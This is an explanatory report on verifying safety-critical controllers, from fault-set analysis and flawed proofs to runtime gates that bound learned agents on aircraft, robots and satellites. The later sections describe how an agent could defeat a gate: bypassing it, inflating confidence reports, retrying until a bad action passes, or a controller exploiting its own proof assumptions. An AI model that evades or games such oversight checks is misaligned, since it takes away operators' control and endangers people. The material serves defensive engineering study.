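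Whether such differences matter depends on the target. For the flood barrier at the Princess Marijke locks, Volk and colleagues proposed a closing probability of 0.9999, which limits the combined probability of all causes of failure to 10^-4. A double failure that prevents closure would be negligible at 10^-6, but at 5 × 10^-5 it would use up half of this allowance, and at 4 × 10^-4 it would exceed it.

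But many double failures are harmless, so their total probability can greatly overstate the danger. Engineers need to know which combinations can cause an accident.

### Finding the dangerous combinations

Deductive cause-consequence analysis uses a model checker to find the smallest combinations of faults that can cause a given hazard. *Qualitative and quantitative analysis of safety-critical systems with S#* (Leupolz, Knapp and colleagues, 2018) applies it to the Elbe Tunnel in Hamburg. Vehicles above a certain height must use the tunnel's new tube, because they would hit the ceiling of the old one. A control system monitors the approach and closes the tunnel if such a vehicle is heading for the old tube.

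The analyst first lists all the faults F and adds their effects to the model. For each set of faults Γ, the model checker then searches for a run that reaches the hazard H before any fault outside Γ has occurred. If there is no such run, Γ is safe, which Leupolz and colleagues write as

K ⊨ ¬(only(Γ) U H).

Here K is the model, only(Γ) means that no fault outside Γ is present, and U means "until". A set of faults is critical if it is not safe, and a critical set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is critical.

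The tunnel model has 13 faults. Each of the five sensors can miss a vehicle or report one that is not there, and the other three faults concern drivers, who may use the wrong lane or drive too slowly. These faults can combine into 8,192 sets, but the program had to check only 35 of them to analyse collisions, which took about a second. It could skip the rest because any set that contains a critical set is also critical, and any subset of a safe set is also safe. For example, every critical set for collisions includes an overheight vehicle in the left lane, so checking the other twelve faults together can show that all 4,096 sets without this fault are safe.

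Leupolz and colleagues found five minimal critical sets for collisions, each with two faults. In one, the faults are an overheight vehicle in the left lane and slow traffic. Two overheight vehicles pass the first sensor side by side, so the system counts only one. The faster vehicle then causes the system to switch off one stage of monitoring, and the slower one reaches the last sensor after that sensor has also switched off. False alarms are easier to cause because any of five faults can trigger one alone.

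With such a list, an engineer can defend excluding five particular pairs rather than all double failures. The list can also include shared causes, because one fault in the model may affect several components, as slow traffic can affect every vehicle. If a shared cause modeled this way can produce the hazard on its own, it appears as a minimal critical set with a single member.

The analysis depends on what the analyst puts into the model, so a fault that nobody listed cannot appear in any minimal critical set. The model also contains only two overheight vehicles and one vehicle that is high but still fits the old tube. Leupolz and colleagues report that these three vehicles were enough to find all minimal critical sets, but anyone who adapts the model to another road would have to check this again.

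Leupolz and colleagues also tested a common practice in which an engineer multiplies the probabilities of the faults in each minimal critical set, then adds up the results. With the fault probabilities for one time step, this gives 1.05 × 10^-4 for a collision. They then calculated the probability of a collision within 50 steps from all possible runs of the model and got 2.0 × 10^-7, about 500 times lower. Multiplying the probabilities does not account for the order and timing in which the faults must occur. For false alarms, it gave 2.5%, while the value from the runs was 5.5%. Using each fault's probability over all 50 steps does not solve the problem, because the sum for false alarms is then 1.07, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

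Multiplication can therefore give a result that is too high or too low. Calculating from runs avoids this error, but it needs a probability for every fault and took between 3 and 17 minutes per design, compared with seconds for the critical sets. The calculation from runs also helped to compare designs. One version without the vehicle counter reduced false alarms to 3.2% and made collisions slightly less likely, with no new sensors.

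### How much can the environment deviate?

Deductive cause-consequence analysis needs a list of faults, while the method of Meira-Góes and colleagues needs only a model of normal use. Their method exposed the bug in the Therac-25. It computes the safe environmental envelope, the set of maximal deviations that the controller tolerates.

The program first adds transitions to the environment so that any action can lead from any state to any state. It combines this environment with the controller and finds all the ways to reach a violation. Then it removes added transitions until no violation is reachable, but keeps every transition that belongs to normal use. There are usually several ways to do this, and the program keeps only the maximal results. Engineers can also supply a constraint that rules out physically impossible behaviour.

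For the Therac-25, the envelope excludes the case where a nurse selects electron mode, moves the cursor back up and switches to X-ray mode. The machine could then fire before the flattener was in place. The older Therac-20 tolerated this sequence because its hardware blocked the beam. When Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the Therac-25's terminal to ignore keystrokes until the turntable had stopped, its envelope matched the Therac-20's.

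They also studied a pump that gives pain medicine to hospital patients and must not deliver any after a power failure. It stays safe if a nurse changes the settings again or switches it off early, but not if someone unplugs it unexpectedly. A hospital would have to keep the pump plugged in, or the manufacturer would have to change the design. An electronic voting machine was unsafe if a voter left without confirming the vote, because a corrupt official could then change the vote. Such fraud has happened in the United States.

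In the worst case, computing time grows exponentially with the number of environment states multiplied by the number of controller states. The pump model has 11 environment states and 105 controller states. The program analysed it in about two seconds using a shortcut that skips redundant cases, but had not finished after five minutes without it. The BesW model is far larger than anything in this study. The method also adds transitions only between states already in the model, so if the modeller forgot a state, such as a half-open valve, no deviation in the envelope will include it.

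### Learning assumptions from simulations

Some controllers work with continuous quantities and have states that can't easily be listed. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) presents EPIcuRus, a program that infers assumptions for such systems from simulations. EPIcuRus runs a component on many inputs, records whether it meets a requirement each time, and looks for a formula that separates the passing inputs from the failing ones. A model checker then tries to prove that the component always meets the requirement when its inputs satisfy the formula. If the proof fails, EPIcuRus runs more tests and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of time.

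EPIcuRus finds the formula by genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate formulas and keeps the best. An earlier version used decision trees, which can only compare one input at a time with a constant, so they can express "x is below 3 and y is below 5" but not "2x + y is below 8". Gaaloul and colleagues tested both versions and random search on 32 combinations of a requirement and a type of input signal. Genetic programming found an assumption that the model checker could prove sufficient in 31 cases, decision trees in 26 and random search in 22.

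One component controls a small satellite's orientation. When the satellite already points in the right direction, the component should command almost no torque from a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns the satellite. The model checker found that some inputs violate this requirement. The engineers traced the failure to unrealistic inputs and wrote an assumption that combines the satellite's rotation speed and the wheels' momentum in an expression with ten terms.

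EPIcuRus could produce formulas close to this one, but the model checker could not prove that such complex formulas were sufficient. When Gaaloul and colleagues prioritized provable assumptions, EPIcuRus found simpler ones in about six hours. These exclude more inputs than necessary, as does the limit on sensor error for the water tank.

Engineers still have to compare the formula with the values that the rest of the satellite can produce. They should also ask why the component fails on the excluded inputs. If the component has a bug, EPIcuRus may return an assumption that excludes the inputs that trigger the bug, and the proof will then succeed without the bug being fixed.

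## How can a proof be correct and the controller still unsafe?

A proof that C ∥ E ⊨ P can be correct even though the deployed system is unsafe. The assumption E may exclude situations the controller handles badly, as an EPIcuRus formula does when it hides a bug. E may also stop being true after the proof is finished, or the running program may differ from the model C.

### Proofs that do not test the controller

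The claim "every run satisfies P" is true if there are no runs, and logicians call such a claim vacuously true. Suppose an engineer models the water tank with an accurate sensor and an empty tank at the start, then adds by mistake that the sensor always reads at least 3. No starting state meets all these assumptions, so the model checker's queue starts empty. The checker reports no violation, even for a controller that never runs the pump.

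An engineer can detect such a contradiction by asking the model checker for an example run. It is harder to notice assumptions that allow many runs but none in which the controller matters. For example, if no water ever flows in at level 3 or above, the tank cannot overflow even with the pump disconnected.

Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, describe this problem and a less obvious one, using the example of a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. Differential dynamic logic can express both program steps and continuous motion, and they carry out the proofs in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. In each round of the model, the environment sets the obstacle's position and a driving program requests an acceleration. A safety controller accepts the request or brakes instead, and the car then moves for up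 to T seconds. The proof treats the driving program as a black box, so safety should depend only on the safety controller.

Let x be the car's position, v its speed and x_c the position of the obstacle. The requirement is x ≤ x_c, and the environment assumption is

x_c − x ≥ v²/(2b).

The right-hand side is the car's stopping distance if it brakes at rate b. The assumption seems reasonable because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car.

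The faulty safety controller accepts a request whenever

x_c − x ≥ vT + AT²/2,

where A is the highest acceleration the driving program may request. The right-hand side is the farthest the car can travel in one round. The controller thus makes sure that the car does not hit the obstacle in this round, but it ignores whether the car can still stop afterwards.

In Selvaraj and colleagues' example, each control round lasts T = 1 second, and the car can accelerate at up to A = 2 m/s² and brake at b = 3 m/s². The car is stationary, 1 metre from the obstacle, when the driving program requests an acceleration of 1.8 m/s². The controller accepts the request because the car can travel at most 1 metre in this round. One second later, the car has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 m/s. It needs 1.8²/6 = 0.54 metres to stop but has only 0.1 metres left, so it will hit a real obstacle.

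In the model, however, the environment assumption must hold again at the start of the next round. It now requires the obstacle to be at least 0.54 metres ahead, which excludes every run where the obstacle stays in place. KeYmaera X can then prove that the car never hits the obstacle, because the only runs left are those in which it has moved away.

Selvaraj and colleagues call this an exploiting controller. Its assumption depends on the car's speed, so the controller can make the assumption false by letting the car go too fast. Under Abadi and Lamport's stepwise definition, the guarantee ends soon after the assumption fails, so the later crash does not contradict the proof. Selvaraj and colleagues add that a monitor that triggers a fallback when the assumption fails would act too late, because the controller has already taken the unsafe action. Programs that compute controllers from requirements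 can have the same problem, because they may satisfy "if the assumption holds, then the requirement holds" by producing a controller that makes the assumption false.

To rule out exploiting controllers, Selvaraj and colleagues add a condition on the loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start, remains true after every round and implies the requirement. Whenever the invariant holds, the environment must still be able to leave the obstacle in place. The faulty proof's invariant, x ≤ x_c, fails this check because in the example it holds after one second, when the environment can no longer leave the obstacle in place.

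A stronger invariant, v² ≤ 2b(x_c − x), states that the car can still stop in time. It passes the check, but the faulty controller does not keep it true, so the proof fails as it should. The corrected controller accepts a request only if

x_c − x ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).

The last term is the distance the car needs to stop from the highest speed it could reach in this round. In the example, the right-hand side is about 1.67 metres, so the controller refuses the request.

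Another model keeps the faulty controller but adds the assumption that the driving program never requests an acceleration that would take the car farther in one round than its current braking distance. The obstacle is always at least that far away, so the car cannot hit it whatever the safety controller does. But under this assumption the car never moves, because it starts at rest, where its braking distance is zero.

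Selvaraj and colleagues detect this error by removing the safety controller from the model. If the invariant still holds after every round, the proof provides no evidence about the controller. Asking for an example run would not reveal the error, because the model does have runs that satisfy the requirement.

KeYmaera X proves all three models safe without these checks, including the two faulty ones. Once the checks are added, only the corrected model passes, and it needs the stronger invariant. A check can therefore fail because the invariant is too weak, even when the controller is not faulty.

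Rijkswaterstaat could try something similar with BesW by removing one control rule at a time from the model and rechecking the 40 properties. If all 40 still held without a given rule, the verification would provide no evidence that the rule is right.

### An assumption that expired

Even an assumption that is neither contradictory nor too strong can become false when engineers reuse a program. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded at an altitude of about 3,700 metres. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that the developers had reused from Ariane 4.

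The software was part of the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One of its functions aligned the system before launch and calculated a value related to horizontal velocity. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in the flight, so the value became too large to convert and caused an error.

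The specification required the unit to shut down after such an error. The rocket carried two units, but both ran the same software on nearly the same measurements. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, describes their failure as simultaneous. The rocket then had no information about its orientation.

Someone could have correctly proved that the conversion never fails on Ariane 4 by assuming a suitable bound on horizontal velocity. The proof would still have been valid for the unchanged code on Ariane 5, but its assumption would have been false. To notice this, an engineer would have had to compare the bound with the new trajectory. The developers had left Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the specification for the inertial system, and their tests of the complete flight control system simulated the output of the inertial units instead of using real units.

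The alignment function that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement from Ariane 4. The developers had protected other conversions in the same part of the code against this kind of error. They could have removed the assumption by protecting this conversion too, or by stopping the function at lift-off.

### Code that differs from its specification

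A model may also be unable to represent a particular error. Selvaraj and colleagues use a logic whose variables are real numbers of any size. If someone modelled the alignment function in this logic without the 16-bit limit, the conversion could never fail in the model. A proof about the model would then be correct, but the program could still crash.

Programmers can also make mistakes when they turn a specification into code. At the Maeslant barrier, developers wrote the C++ code for BOS by hand from specifications in Z. Madlener, Smetsers and van Eekelen (2010), in *A Formal Verification Study on the Rotterdam Storm Surge Barrier*, examined the component that determines whether the water level is excessive. *Formal Specification and Verification of the Maeslant Barrier* (2025) reports that they translated its code into the language of PVS, a program for checking proofs, and compared it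 with the Z specification. They found several discrepancies.

The checks in the 1990s did not cover the code, so they could not have revealed these differences. Where the code and the specification differ, either could be wrong, since a programmer may have corrected an error in the code without updating the specification. In both cases, a proof about the specification no longer applies to that part of the program, which matters especially if that part helps decide whether the barrier closes.

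The translation into PVS can also introduce errors, for example if it treats numbers differently from the C++ compiler. For the new BesW software, Rijkswaterstaat would need to compare the code and the model again whenever either changes.

### How often would the barrier fail to close?

The BesW proof covers the logic of one program, but protecting Rotterdam depends on the whole barrier closing. Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026) reports that Dutch law limits the probability that a storm surge barrier fails to close when needed. For the Maeslant barrier, the limit is 1 in 100. The law sets no limit for failure to reopen, although river water can build up behind a closed barrier.

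Mooyaart (2025), in *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance*, calculates that failures to close account for more than 70% of the expected frequency of flooding in Rotterdam. The rest comes from structural collapse and from water levels that rise too high even with the barrier closed.

The original design allowed the barrier to fail only once in 1,000 closures. Soon after its completion, experts at Rijkswaterstaat doubted that it met this target, and in 2003 the Dutch company NRG estimated the probability of failure at about 1 in 10. Mooyaart gives two main reasons. The designers had estimated a single failure probability for all software tasks, while NRG estimated one for each task, and even the lowest of NRG's values was higher than the designers' total. The designers had also assumed a high-standard safety organisation, which Rijkswaterstaat had not set up. The estimate rose a hundredfold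 mostly because the analysts changed their assumptions, not because the barrier had deteriorated that much.

*Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* (Bijl, 2006) reported that outside reviewers considered a failure probability of 1 in 100 achievable after improvements. The study found that, compared with the original target, this would raise the water levels used to assess the dikes between the barrier and Rotterdam by up to 20 centimetres. A probability of 1 in 50 would raise them by almost 40 centimetres. According to Mooyaart, Rijkswaterstaat adopted the weaker requirement, which meant raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes.

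To meet the weaker requirement, Rijkswaterstaat changed how it maintains the barrier and introduced formal procedures for staff to repair failures during a closure. The designers had automated the barrier to avoid human error, but it now depends on people to reach its target. Mooyaart reports that the managers still struggle to meet even this requirement.

Waasdorp (2025), in *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact on the Maeslant barrier's Non-Closure*, examined the fault tree behind the current estimate, a diagram that shows which combinations of failures prevent a closure. The tree gives a failure probability of 0.07 before repairs by staff are counted. The most important cause is the software that controls the dock doors on both banks, and the total would fall by a fifth if this software were one reliability class better. Another frequent cause is the failure of a particular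 motherboard. Waasdorp notes that the software probabilities come from an outdated method, and that the tree gives some components a failure probability of exactly 0.

BesW sends the commands to the dock doors, so a verified version might reduce one of the largest contributions to the total. But the proof does not provide a new probability for the fault tree. Analysts would still have to estimate how likely the code is to differ from the model and how likely a situation outside the assumptions is to occur. The proof also does not prevent a motherboard failure. Waasdorp listed trouble with BesW among events that the current analysis may have missed, but could not estimate its effect because Rijkswaterstaat does not disclose how often it occurs.

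Waasdorp asked four experts how much such missing events might add to the failure probability, and their median estimates averaged 5%. If this is a relative increase, it raises a probability of 0.01 to only 0.0105, but if it is a separate event with probability 0.05, it raises the result of the fault tree from 0.07 to 0.12. Waasdorp makes both calculations, as well as a third that combines the individual events as if they were independent and gives between 0.31 and 0.34, but warns against taking the third result literally.

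These numbers are too uncertain to replace the official estimate, but they suggest that the fault tree has a weakness similar to the BesW proof's, since neither accounts for failures that the analysts left out. The barrier has never faced a storm as severe as the one it was designed for, so experience cannot yet test this.

### What a failed guarantee tells an investigator

Defenders of formal verification can reply that tests and fault trees also depend on assumptions, and that a proof forces engineers to write many of them down. If a controller violates a correctly proved property, either an assumption was false or the real system differed from the model. An investigator can check each assumption against the recorded events, then the code against the model. Engineers can do the same before an accident. A written bound on horizontal velocity would have given the Ariane 5 team a number to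 compare with the new trajectory.

Formal methods have also found faults in real designs. According to a presentation published by Interreg North Sea (2026), model checking revealed that control software for the CMS particle detector at CERN could stop responding, and formal methods found subtle bugs in Amazon's DynamoDB database service. The electricity fault in the BesW design is another example. Engineers can correct such faults whether or not the final proof covers every situation.

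Written assumptions are most useful when someone can measure whether they hold, as with a limit on velocity. They are less useful when the controller exploits them, because such an assumption looks reasonable until someone checks how it interacts with the controller's decisions. Investigators may also overlook unwritten assumptions, such as that numbers can be arbitrarily large.

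## Can a verified gate bound an agent whose workings are unknown?

In the car example of Selvaraj and colleagues, the proof treated the driving program as a black box, and a safety controller checked each of its requests. Engineers can put a similar gate around a learned agent to permit or refuse each action it proposes. If the gate refuses, a fallback takes over, such as a simple controller that brakes the car. Engineers write and verify the gate and the fallback, but they don't have to prove anything about the agent. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Collins Aerospace, 2020) explains that the agent may still behave unexpectedly, but that this should not affect the safety of the whole system.

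### From Simplex to shielding

In the 1990s, researchers developed the Simplex architecture so that engineers could test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it was running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without any guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system.

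The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) calls the states from which recovery is certain the safe controller's region of attraction. For the car, this region contains every combination of speed and distance at which the car can still stop. The monitor switches too late if engineers overestimate the region, and interrupts the other controller unnecessarily if they underestimate it.

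Some later gates adjust a command instead of rejecting it. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that look for the safe command closest to the one the agent proposed.

Shielding applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish shields that list the permitted actions before the agent chooses from shields that check the chosen action and replace it if necessary. Both kinds can also work during training, when the agent tries actions whose effects it does not know. Pranger and Könighofer report that few reinforcement learning projects use shields, because the tools are hard to combine and someone has to write a formal model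 of the environment. Their Python library solves the first problem, but users still have to write the model themselves except in a set of small grid worlds.

### Working backwards from an overflow

Engineers compute a gate by working backwards from the unsafe states. Suppose a learned agent now decides at each step whether to run the water tank's pump. As before, at most one unit flows in per step, and a running pump removes two.

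The unsafe state is level 5, which the water can reach only from level 4. If the pump always works and the sensor is accurate, the gate must therefore forbid "pump off" at level 4. Level 4 is not a trap (a state in which every action could lead to an overflow), because "pump on" lowers the water to level 2 or 3. This means the gate doesn't need to restrict the agent at levels 0 to 3.

Now suppose the pump may fail for one step, but never two steps in a row. Level 4 becomes a trap unless the pump has just failed, since even "pump on" may now lead to an overflow. To keep the tank out of this trap, the gate must also forbid "pump off" at level 3. "Pump on" remains safe there, because if the pump fails and the tank rises to level 4, the pump must work in the next step. Level 2 leads to level 3 at worst, so there are no further traps. The gate forbids "pump off" at levels 3 and 4, and its fallback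 is to run the pump.

If the sensor can be wrong, the gate must forbid every action that would be unsafe at any level consistent with the reading. For example, if the sensor can read up to 1 too low, then when it reads 2, the true level may be 2 or 3.

| Pump | Sensor | Readings at which the gate forbids "pump off" |
|---|---|---|
| always works | true | 4 |
| always works | up to 1 too low | 3 and 4 |
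| may fail for one step | true | 3 and 4 |
| may fail for one step | up to 1 too low | 2, 3 and 4 |

The calculation doesn't use the agent's training, code or goals, so the gate works even for an agent that tries to make the tank overflow. However, the calculation does rely on the environment assumptions. If two units could flow in during one step, the gate in the first row would be wrong, because the agent could leave the pump off at level 3 and the water would rise straight to 5.

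Pranger and Könighofer do the same calculation with probabilities. They define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′).

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′. m(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any way of acting could achieve from s′. If the model contains opponents, the calculation assumes they act to make a violation as likely as possible. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold, such as 0.05. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield permits the least risky one.

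Suppose water flows into the tank with probability 0.5 at each step, and the pump fails with probability 0.01, independently each time. Over the next 15 steps, "pump off" at level 4 has a risk slightly above 0.5, while "pump on" has a risk of about 0.005. "Pump off" at level 3 has a risk of about 0.0025, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 permits it.

But the threshold limits the risk of a single decision, calculated as if all later choices were the safest possible. An agent that keeps letting the water rise to level 4 runs a 0.005 risk of overflow in every step it spends there, even with the pump on. After 200 such steps, the probability of an overflow is about 0.63.

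### A guarantee that holds for every agent

In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove under what conditions a gate's guarantee holds regardless of the agent. They consider the worst agent they can define, which knows the true state of the environment, every random event so far and the gate's current list of permitted actions, and can plan over many steps to cause a violation. A guarantee that holds for this agent also holds for any real one.

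Before each decision, the gate produces a set of permitted actions. An action is viable if it respects the safety property and leaves the system in a state from which the fallback can still take over. The gate makes an error if the set contains any action that is not viable.

Wan and colleagues also require a no-bypass condition, meaning the agent can affect the environment only through the gate. The gate also must not relax its checks based on anything the agent tells it. If it skipped a check whenever the agent reported high confidence, the agent could get any action through by always reporting high confidence. The gate may use the agent's suggestions to shorten the list of permitted actions, since a shorter list cannot introduce an error.

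The first part of the theorem concerns a single step. The highest probability with which any agent can carry out a non-viable proposal equals the probability that the gate's set contains one. An agent can carry out a non-viable proposal only if the gate permits it, which means the set contains an error. Conversely, whenever the set contains an error, the worst-case agent proposes that action. Engineers who want this protection against every agent therefore have to make sure that the whole set is correct.

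The second part covers a run of T steps. It needs a certificate from the design stage, which shows that the property holds throughout any run made up of viable actions and uses of the fallback, provided that the gate had made no error before each use. Then

P(violation) ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + … + ε_T) + η.

The gate usually cannot observe the exact state, so it uses a range of states that should contain the true one. Γ is the probability that the true state falls outside this range at some point during the run. ε_t is the probability that the gate's computation at step t permits an action that is not viable for at least one state in the range. η is the probability that the certificate fails, for instance because a disturbance is too strong for the fallback. A violation requires at least one of these errors, so its probability is at most the sum of their probabilities.

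No term in the bound depends on the agent, so a company could retrain the agent or replace it mid-run without changing the bound.

For the tank with both weaknesses, Γ is the probability that the sensor ever reads more than 1 too low, and η is the probability that the pump ever fails twice in a row. The ε terms are zero because the gate looks up its answer in a fixed table and so makes no random errors. If Γ is 0.001 and η is 0.002 over a year, the probability of an overflow in that year is at most 0.003 for any agent.

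Γ has to cover the whole run. If engineers know only that the range contains the true state with probability 0.999 at each step, the probability of at least one error over 1,000 steps could be as high as 1, and the bound would be useless.

The theorem assumes that engineers already know which actions are viable and already have the certificate. Wan and colleagues do not discuss how to obtain either, which is the hardest part of the work. Both depend on a model of the environment. If two units of water can flow in at once, a value of 0.002 for η is wrong, and the theorem provides no way to detect the error. The theorem also assumes a single gate, so a system with several gates on different channels would need a new analysis. Wan and colleagues add a second theorem on the limits of any gate that cannot distinguish between two states that require different decisions.

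### When the agent can try again

Some gates test each proposal separately, for example by scoring it with a learned model or running a set of random simulations. Suppose such a test admits 5% of bad actions. That error rate may be acceptable if the agent makes one proposal per decision, but many planning programs propose another action after each refusal and carry out the first one that passes.

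Wan and colleagues consider a situation in which all the proposals are bad and the tests make their errors independently. The probability that at least one bad action passes within k tries is then

1 − 0.95^k,

which is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50. The agent does not need to have any harmful intention for this to happen.

The probability depends on how the test's errors are related. If the test makes the same mistake about every proposal, the probability stays at 0.05 however many times the agent tries. In the worst case, the errors never coincide, and the probability reaches 0.5 after 10 tries and 1 after 20.

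One remedy is to limit the number of tries and make each test stricter. With at most 50 proposals per decision and an error rate of 0.1% per test, the chance of any error in a decision is at most 5%, however the errors are related, although a stricter test usually refuses more good actions too. Wan and colleagues recommend computing the set of permitted actions by a fixed procedure instead. The tank's gate does this, so it refuses "pump off" at level 4 every time the agent proposes it.

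### Gates on aircraft and satellites

In late 2022, the US Air Force and the military research agency DARPA gave AI models control of the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. According to The Air Current, the gate around them is a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the AI, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. In 2023 the AI flew mock dogfights against a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base reported that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot of the Air Force's Test Pilot School, told The Air Current that none of the tests was riskier than normal F-16 flying.

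The safety trips date from the late 1990s, and the engineers did not change them for the AI. The main practical attraction of a gate is that the same one can serve many experimental controllers. But the fallback here includes a trained pilot in the cockpit, which few other learned agents have.

In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, as they report in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), tested a gate with a mathematical proof on the same aircraft. It mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude:

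command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup.

The weight λ is close to 0 far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup manoeuvre is safe. The proof models the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to fly above 22,700 feet and then below 18,700 feet, and the gate kept the aircraft between those altitudes. In other tests, it kept the aircraft out of a forbidden area. Measured accelerations did exceed their limits by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's response to commands is more complicated than in the model. Singletary and colleagues nevertheless count all 14 tests as successes.

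The theorem of Wan and colleagues implies that it should not matter whether the commands come from a human or a neural network. A pilot who tries to exceed the limits is also a harder test than a cooperative agent, although five flights can include only a few of the strategies an agent might discover. An earlier paper, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), applied a related gate to a neural network flying a detailed model of the VISTA, but only in simulation.

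A learned agent has also controlled a satellite. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues report in *LeLaR* (2025) that on 30 October 2025 their neural network turned InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, to within one degree of its target in 114 seconds. They had trained the network entirely in simulation. A monitor called the Safety Cage would have switched the network off if the satellite had turned faster than 20 degrees per second around any axis.

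According to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), the monitor never had to intervene in the reported experiments. The experiments are therefore evidence that the network worked, but they did not test the gate. The fallback was to send no more commands, which was acceptable because InnoCube gets enough power even while tumbling. A robot arm holding something might instead have to keep holding it or retreat in a controlled way.

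Flight reports do not always make such differences clear. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) recommends reporting how much authority the learned agent had, how often safety systems intervened and what the fallback did.

### A proof that failed on a real robot

Jäger and colleagues tested their gate more thoroughly, on a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 metre of a planned path. Every 0.05 seconds, the gate predicts where the proposed command will take the robot and checks whether a verified fallback could still recover from there. The proof uses simple equations of motion that leave out wheel slip. To trigger the gate, the team reversed the main controller's steering commands for a few seconds at a time.

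In simulations with the same simple equations, it was enough to look one step ahead. The robot stayed within 1 metre in all 4,000 runs and never strayed more than 0.982 metres. On the real robot, the same one-step gate let it stray by up to 11 metres. The team then made the gate look further ahead, in tests on circular paths with one or two fallback controllers:

| Steps ahead | Interventions | Violations | Largest deviation |
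|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The violations occurred because the environment model was too simple, not because of the agent, since the gate has to cope with any command. Jäger and colleagues noticed the problem in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and noisy sensors, where one step was also too few and ten seemed enough. On the real robot, ten steps still allowed three violations, all with the pair of fallbacks.

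The team then put the gate around a learned agent that imitates recorded driving. With a 12-step prediction, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, and the longest intervention lasted about a second. The gate took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average, so speed was not an obstacle. These are good results for a learned agent on real hardware, but they depend on a safety margin the team found by experiment. The original proof does not show that 12 or 15 steps are enough on rougher pavement.

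### Safe but useless, and harms outside the property

An agent can pass every check and still do its job badly, like the controller that kept the tank empty by always running the pump. If an agent keeps proposing forbidden actions, the fallback controls the system instead. Wan and colleagues note that a poor agent reduces performance in this way without weakening the bound.

Safety and the task can conflict even for a capable agent. Hobbs and colleagues tested a neural network on a small satellite whose sensor had to point within 30 degrees of a target and stay at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. After about 1,250 seconds, the Sun came too close to the target for the sensor to meet both requirements. The network kept the sensor away from the Sun but no longer met the pointing requirement. The network did this on its own, but a gate enforcing only the Sun limit would have permitted the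 same loss of the target. A separate program that analyses activity inside the network predicted a decline from about 900 seconds. Such a warning gives operators time to react, although it is a statistical estimate without a proof.

Engineers can make the gate check part of the task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing gates mostly prevent collisions and keep vehicles on the road. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the car able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget. The agent could still choose a poor route, as long as the mission remains possible.

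A gate also doesn't protect against harms that its verified property doesn't cover. In some of the VISTA tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The gate had limits for altitude, position and acceleration, but none for speed, and its model left out the equation for changes in airspeed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the airflow.

Such gaps follow from the way engineers build gates. Pranger and Könighofer advise modelling only the features of the environment that matter for the property, to keep the calculation manageable. The tank's model contains the water level and the state of the pump, but not where the pumped water goes, so the gate permits every step even if the water floods a neighbour's cellar. An engineer could add the cellar to the model and forbid flooding it, but would then need further assumptions about how much water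 the drain can carry and how quickly the cellar fills.

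## How are assumptions stated for driverless cars, and have they held?

A driverless car's safety controller depends on assumptions such as how hard the car in front can brake and how fast a pedestrian can step into the road. Engineers can't look these numbers up in a design document, because other road users aren't part of a designed system. Car makers and standards bodies have instead tried to specify where and when a car may drive itself, and what engineers may assume about the traffic there.

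### Where and when the car may drive

The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which developers designed an automated driving system. ISO's standard *Road Vehicles* (2023) specifies how to describe it. The description must cover scenery (fixed things such as roads, junctions and traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather, light and data connections) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car itself).

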